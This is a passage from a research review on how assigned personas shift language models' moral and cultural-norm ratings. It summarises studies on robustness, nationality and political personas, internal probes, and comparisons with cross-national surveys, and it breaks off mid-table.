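- **Moral robustness:** R = 1/σ̄. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the model's repeated ratings for one character and one question, averaged over all characters and questions.
- **Moral susceptibility:** S = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ₃₀)/30. Each τ belongs to one question. It is the standard deviation, across the characters, of the model's average rating for that question.

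R is high when a model gives the same rating every time it plays the same character. S is high when its ratings depend a lot on which character it plays.

| Model family | Models tested | R | Repeat noise in points (1/R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10–14 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.67–0.71 |
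| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77–0.92 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most robust model, at 108. DeepSeek V3 was the least robust, at 3.3, and both Grok models scored almost the same. Susceptibility varied much less, from about 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Scout to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a change of character moves all these models by similar amounts, while their repeat noise differs by a factor of about 30. The spread between characters is about 80 times the repeat noise in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but less than three times in Grok 4. An auditor could therefore learn a good deal about Claude Sonnet 4.5 from one answer per persona, but rather little about Grok 4.

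Model family accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and size has no systematic effect. Larger versions of a model tended to be slightly more susceptible, but the trend could easily be chance. Costa and colleagues did not vary the training themselves, but they infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, and susceptibility from pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. The inference about robustness is plausible, since developers differ most in their post-training. The inference about susceptibility is weaker, because it rests partly on finding no clear difference between families. Family still accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, and a test on 15 models could miss a real difference.

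For an auditor, the name "robustness" is misleading, because R covers only repeats of an identical prompt. A model can score well on R and still change its answer when someone rewords the question, as GPT-4.1 did when its instructions were moved. R also falls quickly as the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, rises. Costa and colleagues used 0.1, close to the minimum, so a product that runs at a higher setting will be noisier than the table suggests.

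Susceptibility compares characters with each other, not with the default, so it doesn't measure the shift either. If every character raised a rating by one point, S would be zero even though every answer had changed. The researchers also collected answers without a persona, and relative to these, one character raised the models' average score for authority from 2.55 to 4.58 and for purity from 1.95 to 4.40.

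The benchmark also scores answers to a questionnaire about general considerations, not verdicts on concrete acts. A character who puts great weight on authority may still find nothing wrong with how Sarah ate her dinner, so a high S is a reason to test verdicts directly but can't replace that test.

### Who is to blame in a contested quarrel

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had models judge particular people's conduct in 131 dilemmas from Scruples, a collection of Reddit judgments. They chose only stories where equal numbers of people had blamed the writer and the others involved. A model rated each story from 1 (the writer is to blame) to 5 (the others are), so an even split among people corresponds to 3. Personas that disagreed then debated each other, but only their first ratings are relevant here.

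The researchers sampled 500 personas, each a combination of six attributes. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

| Attribute | Values | Effect on GPT-4o's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 | Older personas blame the author slightly more |
| Gender | Male, female or non-binary | Male personas blame the author more |
| Country | China, United States, Brazil, France, Nigeria or India | Chinese personas blame the author most, French ones least |
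| Social class | Lower, middle or upper | No significant effect |
| Political ideology | Left or right, libertarian or authoritarian | Large: the authoritarian right blames the author most, the libertarian left least |
| Personality | High or low on one of five traits | Large: conscientious personas blame the author more, open and agreeable ones less |

GPT-4o's default was 2.86, just below the neutral point of 3, so it tilted slightly against the author. Every group of personas had a lower average, meaning that GPT-4o blamed the author more, on average, with a persona than without one. By contrast, Llama and Qwen blamed the author less with a persona, and Qwen often blamed the others.

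Reversing the order of the two options moved GPT-4o's average about as far as adding a persona did. In a check on 100 randomly chosen personas, GPT-4o averaged 2.72, 0.14 below its default. Reversing the options lowered that average by another 0.13, to 2.59. The same reversal raised Llama's average from 2.71 to 3.05, across the midpoint. Both of GPT-4o's shifts are small on a five-point scale, and Liu and colleagues reasonably describe it as relatively robust to the order of the options.

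The ranking of the attributes also needs some caution, because the prompt gave a persona's age or country in a word or two but described each personality trait in a paragraph. The paragraph for low agreeableness described "a person of distrust, immorality, selfishness, competition, arrogance, and apathy", and the one for high openness included "your views are liberal". Some of the effect of personality may come from the length of these descriptions, their moral vocabulary or the politics written into them. Ideology had no such paragraph, so its large effect is more convincing than personality's. The prompt also included an instruction that the model's judgment should reflect every aspect of its identity, which encourages differences between personas.

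The verdict moved by far the most when the persona was a party to the quarrel. When the researchers told GPT-4o to imagine that it was the narrator of the story, its average rose to 3.30 and the blame moved to the others. When they told it to imagine that it was the narrator's opponent, it averaged 1.82. Measured from the average of 2.72, these shifts of 0.58 and 0.90 were about four and six times the average persona shift of 0.14.

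### Reversals that an average conceals

Individual verdicts can switch sides even when the group mean stays below 3. In an invented example, a model rates four dilemmas 2, 2, 4 and 3 without a persona and 4, 2, 2 and 3 with one. The average is 2.75 both times, so the mean shift is zero. But the persona has moved the blame from the author to the others in the first dilemma, and from the others to the author in the third.

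Something like this probably happened in the debates study. GPT-4o's ratings with a persona averaged 2.72 with a standard deviation of 1.19, so many must have been above 3. The researchers also chose pairs of personas that disagreed about a dilemma to debate it, but their averages don't show how many of those pairs were on opposite sides of the midpoint.

Two further numbers would show such reversals. One is the average size of the shift regardless of its sign, which is 1.0 in the invented example. The other is the share of cases in which the verdict switches between acceptable and unacceptable, or from one party to the other, which is half in that example. This share also needs a baseline from rewording. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited their stories without any persona, 58% of the changed verdicts also changed whether the narrator was to blame.

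### Judges, lobbyists and other roles

The evidence on roles and occupations is thinner than on politics or personality, and the broadest study is already old. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, 162 personas that included occupations, religions, nationalities and political figures. As a control, they also used 30 versions of "helpful assistant", reasoning that any difference between these must come from the wording.

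In every model and task, answers varied more across personas than across the 30 control versions, which used synonyms for "helpful assistant". On questionnaires about attitudes such as altruism, traditionalism and the harm of hate speech, answers differed significantly between personas in 44 of 49 combinations of model and attitude, and between control versions in 35. A significant difference between personas therefore isn't enough to show that identity matters, because rewording the control prompt usually produces one too.

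The task closest to judging behaviour was rating how offensive and racist tweets were. GPT-3.5 rated the tweets much less offensive as a comedian than as any other persona. Among the religious personas, the atheist scored lowest on altruism in every model, though it tied with the Jewish persona in one. These differences between personas are not evidence about real comedians or atheists.

People often assign a model a professional role because they expect expertise, but the results here were mixed. On factual questions about law, the best legal persona did better than no persona, but the average legal persona did worse. On questions about health, none of the medical personas did better than no persona. These results don't suggest that telling a model "You are an ethicist" makes its verdicts more accurate.

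Roles and identities also change how often a model answers. On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 refused five times as often when assigned the persona of a "black person" as when assigned that of an "african-american person". If an auditor drops refusals from the average, two personas' scores may be based on different questions, so the auditor has to report the number of refusals alongside the shift.

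A recent test covers more relevant occupations but gives the role to the user rather than the model. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, wrote conversations in which a user mentions their job once and then reasons about their work in neutral terms over four messages. The 20 jobs included judge, police officer, social worker, lobbyist, debt collector and casino pit boss. The user then asked how wrong one of ten acts was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The acts included killing, deceiving, cheating and breaking the law. The researchers ran each combination of job and act 30 times on each of two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for 12,000 conversations in all.

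For killing, Gemini's ratings averaged 99.5 and hardly depended on the user's job. For breaking the law, the most lenient and harshest ratings across jobs differed by 21.7 points in Gemini and 36.2 in GPT-4.1 mini. The jobs at the extremes make some sense. Breaking the law got high ratings when the user was a debt collector or repossession agent and low ones when the user was a community organiser. GPT-4.1 mini gave cheating its highest rating when the user was a casino pit boss. When the user was a judge, GPT-4.1 mini rated breaking the law near the top of the scale and as worse than killing. Gemini's rating in that case was much lower and varied far more between runs.

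Fourie and colleagues gave up on a neutral condition because, in pilot runs, the models attributed some profession to the user even after a generic opening. Without a default verdict, the results can show that a judge and a lobbyist get different ratings, but not which role moves the model away from its usual answer. The researchers also used only one conversation per role, repeated word for word. They matched the conversations for length and complexity and kept the ten acts out of them, but a debt collector's messages still differ from a teacher's in more than the job title. They argue that a model unaffected by the user's role wouldn't produce deviations this large. That doesn't follow from one conversation per role, because the particular text could produce some of the difference. The way the ratings track each profession makes a real role effect likely, but its size remains uncertain.

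Other work on roles is further from everyday norms. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) finds that in clinical cases models favour different ethical values depending on whether an individual, a medical team or a committee makes the decision, but it varies the case, not the model's persona. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compares roles for a moral assistant on six dilemmas, including whistleblowing and a prenatal diagnosis. *EMNLP* (2025) profiles models in the role of a teacher and reports that moral research on that role is scarce. An operator who wants to use a model as a norm oracle in the role of a judge, a cleric or an ethicist will have to run the procedure on that exact role.

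### Changes inside the model

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether a persona changes how a model represents the act it is judging, or only the words of its answer. In eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, they compared two personas, "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican", with an empty system prompt and with "Respond as a helpful AI assistant".

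A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings have similar lists. The researchers used these lists to place about 9,500 common words on two scales inside Llama 3.1 8B, one from liberal to conservative and the other from good to bad. With an empty system prompt, words' positions on the two scales were almost uncorrelated (0.02). With the liberal persona, more liberal words tended to be closer to the good end (a correlation of 0.75), and with the conservative persona, more conservative words did (0.79). The helpful-assistant prompt produced a correlation of only 0.21, so the presence of an instruction can't by itself explain most of the change.

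The researchers then tested moral judgments with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. They trained three kinds of probe while the model had no persona, using pairs of ordinary actions such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is ill and falsely claiming to be ill to skip a shift. All three distinguished acceptable from unacceptable actions about 99% of the time, and they remained accurate when the model had either persona.

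The result was different for contested actions. The researchers wrote 300 of these, on topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions, and expected liberals to endorse half and conservatives the other half. For the conservative half, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% with the liberal persona and 67% to 97% with the conservative one, depending on the probe. The researchers used the same probes with each persona and took the readings before the model began its answer. So the persona changed more than the phrasing of the reply, at least where Americans disagree about politics.

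The readings came from the last position in the prompt, just before the model answers, so they may partly reflect the coming answer. A check on Llama suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers averaged the readings over the user's entire message, the differences between the two personas' concepts had almost the same pattern but were about half as large. The pattern was also similar across the eight models and resembled the differences between language statistics from liberal and conservative media.

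Kozlowski and colleagues used one wording per persona, so the size of these internal changes is uncertain for the same reason as the size of a shift in ratings. They also tested only American politics, and a persona such as "a person from India" might change a model's internal representations more or less than the personas they tested. An auditor can't use a probe to recover the verdict the model would have given without the persona, and has to remove the persona and ask again.

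## Checking nationality against surveys of real societies

Suppose an auditor finds that an Indian persona lowers a model's rating of Sarah's dinner by 0.3 points, and that rewording the prompt doesn't explain the change. The shift could still be too small if people in India object much more strongly to eating with the left hand. The model could also rank the countries wrongly, judging Sarah more harshly with a Swedish persona than with an Indian one when real Swedes mind less. To check for either error, the auditor needs ratings of the same behaviour from people in several societies.

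### The difference ratio and pattern accuracy

In this invented example, people in three societies rate eating with the left hand from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate), and a model estimates each society's average rating.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Model's estimate | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

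The difference ratio is the model's spread across societies divided by the human spread, here 0.3/1.0 = 0.3. The model understates the differences between societies if the ratio is below 1 and exaggerates them if it is above 1. With only two groups, the spread is the gap between them rather than the standard deviation.

Pattern accuracy is the correlation, across societies, between the model's ratings and people's ratings of the same behaviour. The survey averages for societies A, B and C differ from their mean by −1, 0 and 1, and the model's estimates differ from theirs by −0.3, 0.3 and 0. Multiplying these pairs and adding the products gives 0.3. Dividing by √(2 × 0.18), which is 0.6, gives a correlation of 0.5. The model correctly rates society A as the strictest but reverses the order of B and C.

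A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Estimates of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 would have perfect pattern accuracy but a ratio of 0.3, while estimates of 1, 0 and −1 would have a perfect ratio but a correlation of −1. Neither measure changes if the model is half a point too strict everywhere, so the auditor has to report that error separately.

### Ninety societies and 150 scenarios

The Global Study of Everyday Norms provides human ratings suited to this check. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations each, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. Each of the 150 scenarios received a median of 54 ratings per society.

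Eriksson and colleagues used these ratings to test GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They named a society and asked each model to imagine that people from there had rated the scenario, then to estimate the average rating. They did not assign a persona. They asked the question five times for each combination of society and scenario and averaged the answers.

| Model | Difference ratio | Pattern accuracy | Average error in points | Average tilt in points | Respondents the model outperformed |
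|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 | −0.32 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 | −0.64 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 | −0.19 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 | −0.44 | 58% |

The ratio and the correlation are averages over the 150 scenarios. A negative tilt means the model was stricter than the respondents. All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their surveyed size. Depending on the model, 49% to 66% of scenarios had a pattern accuracy below 0.30.

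After examining GPT-5, the researchers preregistered the prediction that the other models' ratios would also be below 1, and they were. Sampling error in the survey explains little of the result, since correcting for it raises the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

The last column compares each model with individual respondents in the same society, averaged over the 90 societies. GPT-5 did better than 94% of respondents in its best society but only 5% in its worst. In the American experiment by Strimling and colleagues, which used different scenarios and a different scale, GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of participants, even with its answers rounded to whole numbers. A model's success in one country is therefore weak evidence that it will do well in others.

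The models gave different societies ratings that were too similar, and testing one society at a time can hide this. Within a society, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87, because they reflected differences between settings, such as what is fine at a party but out of place somewhere more formal. Most of these differences apply everywhere. A tendency to avoid extreme numbers doesn't explain the similarity between societies, because within a society the models' ratings varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely across scenarios as people's did.

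An auditor might be tempted to correct the understatement by doubling the model's differences, but this would usually make the estimates worse. Let *d* be the difference ratio and *r* the pattern accuracy. Leaving aside any error in the overall level, the squared error of the estimated differences, relative to assuming that all societies are alike, is:

1 − 2*rd* + *d*²

With GPT-5's averages, *r* = 0.27 and *d* = 0.49, the relative error is 0.98, so its estimates are barely better than assuming no differences. Doubling the estimates raises *d* to 0.98 and the relative error to 1.43. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over scenarios, but it shows that scaling up the estimates helps only when the model has the pattern largely right.

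### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

Models get the pattern largely right for a few behaviours. GPT-5's average pattern accuracy was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.12 for bargaining, 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other three models.

The easier behaviours seem to be those that people object to as vulgar. The survey asked respondents what someone who disapproved of a scenario would consider the main problem, for example that the behaviour was vulgar, was inconsiderate or lacked sense. Across scenarios, how often people chose "vulgar" correlated with how well the models did at 0.48 to 0.54, after controlling for how much societies differed. The researchers had also preregistered this prediction for the three later models, and it held in all of them. Complaints that a behaviour was inconsiderate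 or lacked sense were not positively associated with the models' performance.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what is vulgar, so the models' training data contains more about them. This is plausible, but it rests on 15 behaviours. The survey also didn't ask about kissing in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia, or about flirting in Kuwait, so nobody can check the models' answers in those cases. Whatever the explanation, an auditor who tests a nationality persona on public kissing will get a flattering result and learn little about how the persona does on bargaining or using a phone.

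### Richer countries and easier countries

The models made smaller errors for more developed societies. With each society's overall tilt removed, a model's error correlated at −0.52 to −0.77 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy.

Two other properties of the societies explain much of this apparent bias towards rich countries. More developed societies tended to have norms closer to the international average, and their average ratings distinguished more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios. Both properties were associated with smaller errors. When the researchers controlled for them, the standardised coefficient for development shrank to between −0.17 and 0.15. It remained statistically significant for GPT-5 and Gemini but not for the other two models. Development and the sharpness of the ratings are closely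 correlated (0.71), so the analysis can't fully separate their effects.

A model that knew nothing about individual societies and gave the same answers for all 90 would still make larger errors for those with unusual norms, because its answers would be most accurate for societies close to the average. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found this problem with questions about values, where the models' profiles of different countries were all close together, near the middle of almost every scale. It concludes that a small distance between a model's answers and a country's isn't enough to show that the model represents that country well. An auditor should therefore report how far each society is from the average as well as how far the model's answers are from the society's.

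### What local languages add

Asking in the local language helped somewhat. The researchers repeated the test for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using a language from each society's survey.

| Model | Difference ratio, English | Difference ratio, local language | Pattern accuracy, English | Pattern accuracy, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.235 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.145 | 0.268 |
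| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.242 | 0.285 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.304 | 0.427 |

The ratio alone can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio doubled, but its pattern accuracy rose by only 0.04. Changing the language can raise or lower a model's ratings for reasons unrelated to the society, and if each society gets a different language, those shifts look like cultural differences.

To test this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Asking about each country in its own language increased the spread of the estimates in three of the four models. The estimated differences between countries then matched the surveyed ones better in GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but each improvement was only about as large as its standard error. The match did not improve in GPT-5 or Claude.

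Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a cleaner test, because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers measured how much of the difference between the two countries' survey responses each model reproduced across scenarios, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. Users who ask in Arabic therefore can't assume that the model will distinguish Algerian norms from Saudi ones.

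### Students and convenience samples

The human ratings did not come from nationally representative samples. On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students, and the mean age was 28. Some of a model's apparent error about a country could therefore reflect differences between that country's students and the rest of its population.

The researchers offer three pieces of evidence against this explanation. On belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice, the survey's national averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those of representative surveys. In the 54 societies with enough students, the students' averages almost matched the full sample's. GPT-5's pattern accuracy was 0.30 when they asked it to estimate university students' ratings, compared with 0.28 with the general prompt.

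The second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because students make up most of the full sample, so the student average and the overall average are bound to be similar. The third is more convincing, since it compares the model's estimates for students with real students' ratings. It seems safe to conclude that models misjudge the differences between these samples, but it is less clear how far they misjudge whole populations, especially where students live very differently from older people. National averages also leave out disagreement within a country.

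### From naming a society to assigning a nationality

The figures above come from prompts that asked what people in India would say, so they don't directly measure how a model judges when told to be Indian. The closest comparison is *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026), in which four models were given 101 questions about values from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. Each prompt either said the user was from a particular country, told the model to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

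They compared each answer with the answers of real people in the country, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible distance). In the table, "Movement" is how far the prompt moved the answer from the model's default in English, and "Gain" is how much closer the prompt brought the answer to those of real people.

| Model | Persona: movement | Persona: gain | Prediction: movement | Prediction: gain | User identity cue: gain |
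|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.261 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 0.209 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.238 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 0.034 | −0.007 |

Personas changed the models' answers considerably but brought them only slightly closer to real people's. Prediction came closer than personas did in three of the four models, and for GPT-5.4 and Gemini it did so in all 13 combinations of language and country. For Claude, the two methods were equally close on average.

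Some of the movement comes from language, because the default prompt was in English and the others were in the language of the national survey. Switching the language without naming a country moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137. This doesn't affect the comparison between persona and prediction, which used the same languages. No prompt can reduce the distance from the survey answers to zero, because a model gives one answer to a question on which people in every country disagree.

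The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and small on trust in institutions and democracy. The models did best on well-known cultural differences, as they did with kissing and flirting.

The 90-society results probably overstate how well nationality personas reproduce everyday norms, because Eriksson and colleagues asked for predictions rather than role-play. Both studies tested GPT-5.4, and on values its predictions were clearly better than its role-play. Extending that finding to manners is an inference, but it is a reason to ask a model "How would people in India rate this?" rather than tell it "You are a person from India".

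Other studies compare the answers models give under nationality personas with people's answers to moral questionnaires. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gave six open models personas from different countries. Llama 3.3 70B was further from people's answers than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B for all five European and all four African countries tested, so a larger model wasn't reliably better. The European personas didn't do better overall either. The average error across models was larger for Ireland (1.96) than for Nigeria (1.32) or Egypt (1.54).

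A difference between national personas is hard to interpret without human answers for comparison. When Liu and colleagues gave models personas for judging quarrels, the Chinese personas strongly emphasised authority and sanctity, while the American ones drew more evenly on all the moral foundations. That could reflect a real difference between the countries or a stereotype. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) is better designed to distinguish the two. It gives models a Chinese persona, an American persona or none, presents a questionnaire in Chinese or English, and compares the results with answers from about 500 people in each country. It finds that American values persist in Chinese models.

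### The early case for cultural prompting

The idea that a nationality persona makes a model less Western comes in large part from Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), whose paper *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. They asked five GPT models ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as trust, religion, abortion and respect for authority.

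A standard method in political science turns the ten answers into a point on a map of cultures. One axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers measured the distance between each model's point and the points for 107 countries and territories. Then, for each place in turn, they told the model that it was an average human being born and living there, and measured again. They averaged over ten wordings of the prompt, except for GPT-3, which had only one.

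| Model | Average distance without nationality | Average distance with nationality | Places where the persona helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

A persona can add the most error where the default was already accurate. For Jordan, the persona reduced GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. The Finnish persona must have moved GPT-4o's answers by at least 2.23 units, although a move of 0.20 would have matched the Finns exactly.

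These models are old, but *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the procedure with open models and again found that naming a nationality brought the answers closer to the survey results for many countries. An automatic search for better prompts improved the match further in several tests on held-out data.

The map can't show whether a persona gets the size or the pattern right, because each distance combines errors in both with any error in the overall level. A model could halve its average distance by moving every persona slightly towards the world average. Tao and colleagues also warn against assuming that answers to a values survey predict what a model does in ordinary use. Their results are a good reason to test a nationality persona, but they don't show that it will judge Sarah's dinner correctly.

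### Whose views the default resembles

In the same study, GPT-4o's default answers were closest to those of Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, and furthest from those of Jordan, Libya and Ghana. All five models leaned towards self-expression values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested 12 models, including several from Chinese developers, and ten of them fell in the self-expression half of the map. The other two couldn't be placed because they refused some of the questions.

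On everyday norms, the models' ratings with no society named lean towards their own estimates for the United States. GPT-5's ratings differed from its American estimates by an average of 0.11 points, and the other models' by 0.11 to 0.20. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also close. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest at 0.16, negligibly ahead of the United States at 0.17. When each model's 90 national profiles were ranked by how close they were to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st, so the American estimates weren't simply the most typical ones.

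The models' default judgments are closer to their picture of American norms than to Americans' own ratings, as the opening section described. A verdict that barely changes under an American persona may therefore still be wrong about Americans.

### Whether such measurements can be trusted

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that a model's apparent culture may be a product of the test. They put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a trivial change of format could look like a change of nationality.

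In another test, researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a life in one country and saving a life in another. When the scale included "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. Without that option, it appeared to value some nationalities above others. An auditor who forces a model to call Sarah's behaviour acceptable or unacceptable may likewise create a difference between personas that a neutral option would remove.

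Khan and colleagues also tested a persona prompt that began "Imagine you are a person from [country]". With this prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the gap between the answers of people in different countries. With a prompt that software optimised on half of the data, the ratio was 1.94. They conclude that people in another country are a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model playing one of its citizens.

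That conclusion is probably too strong. The human answers are probably national averages, which would be close together because averaging removes individual differences. If between 55% and 65% of people in every country say "yes", the national averages differ by at most 0.10, but each individual's answer, coded as 0 or 1, is at least 0.35 from any of those averages. A real person from India could therefore fail this test of whether their answers represent India. The model was also instructed to convince readers that a typical person from the country had chosen the answer, which encourages caricature.

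The evidence on formatting is harder to dismiss, and Nguyen and Ahmad partly confirm it. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%), they found that the noise from repeated runs and reworded prompts was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, while a nationality persona brought GPT-4o an average of only 0.85 units closer to the country concerned. However, their calculation does not show how the noise compares with the differences between one model's national personas.

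*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Across six wordings of the prompt, it finds that wording measurably affects the answers, but this effect seems small compared with that of whether the simulated population has one shared culture or several. Wording made more difference when the population had a single culture. Khan and colleagues themselves say that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

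For everyday norms, the best reply to the objection is that the main result held when Eriksson and colleagues changed the test. They asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in the named society, and separately switched to a scale from 0 to 100. Across all four models and three versions of the prompt, the difference ratio stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 on the same 30 scenarios. The ratio does depend on what the test includes. On a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios, it was between 0.53 and 0.68.

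Instability also can't explain most of the errors in pattern. On a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.6's repeated estimates scored 0.94 and GPT-5.4's scored 0.59, yet the two models had almost the same pattern accuracy. Claude gave nearly the same ranking of societies each time, but for most behaviours that ranking matched the survey poorly.

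## Checking political and religious personas for exaggeration

Models usually exaggerate the differences between political parties, whereas they understate the differences between countries. A model told to be a conservative may condemn behaviour that most conservatives only mildly dislike. The difference ratio is above 1 when a model exaggerates the gap between two parties.

### Two tests for caricature

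A caricature is an answer on behalf of a group that enlarges or invents its difference from other groups. An early method for detecting one comes from Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*. They call a simulated answer a caricature if it meets two conditions:

- **Individuation:** the answer can be told apart from the one the model gives for an unspecified "person".
- **Exaggeration:** the answer plays up the group's defining traits at the expense of the topic.

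The first condition isn't enough, because groups sometimes do disagree. In a forum comment about computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about computers when writing as "a person", but mostly about identity and activism when writing as a nonbinary person. The second comment meets both conditions.

Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 comments for each combination of topic and persona, using 15 personas. To measure individuation, they trained a classifier to distinguish a persona's comments from those of an unspecified person. To measure exaggeration, they built a scale on which 0 corresponds to the unspecified person's comments on the topic and 1 to the persona's comments when the prompt gives no topic. A score near 1 means that the comments mostly reflect the persona's identity rather than the topic.

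In a second setting, an interview, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for every persona. The conservative persona was among the five most exaggerated in both settings, along with the nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific questions, which is a reason to ask a conservative persona about a specific case, such as Sarah's dinner, rather than about table manners in general.

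These tests compare a persona's answers with the model's default answers, but an auditor needs real people's answers to tell whether the persona exaggerates. A conservative persona may mention tradition more often than the default does, for example, but real conservatives may do so too. The tests can also miss stereotypes. GPT-4's "woman" persona had a low exaggeration score even though it praised a new vacuum cleaner for making housework easier.

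### How far models push the two parties apart

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for American parties in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*. They start from an explanation of human stereotypes in which people judge a group by its most representative traits, those much more common in the group than outside it. For example, about 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with less than 2% of the world's population, so people overestimate how many Irish people have it.

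The same calculation works for survey answers. The representativeness of an answer for Republicans is a likelihood ratio:

share of Republicans who give the answer ÷ share of Democrats who give it

Suppose 20% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats choose 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Republicans are then ten times as likely as Democrats to choose 7, even though four in five Republicans choose something else. Someone who pictures the typical Republican choosing 7 has confused the most distinctive answer with the most common one.

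To measure the resulting exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues use this equation:

predicted mean = (1 + γ) × own group's mean − γ × other group's mean

The prediction is correct when γ is 0 and moves the group's mean away from its rival's when γ is positive. For example, if Republicans average 5, Democrats average 3 and γ is 0.9, the predicted Republican mean is 1.9 × 5 − 0.9 × 3 = 6.8. If the model distorts the Democrats equally, their predicted mean is 1.9 × 3 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.2. The predicted gap is then 5.6 and the real gap is 2, so the difference ratio is 2.8. Whenever the model distorts both parties equally, the ratio is 1 + 2γ.

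Jeoung and colleagues estimated γ on ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. A positive γ means the model exaggerated a real difference in the right direction.

| | γ, election survey | γ, moral foundations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
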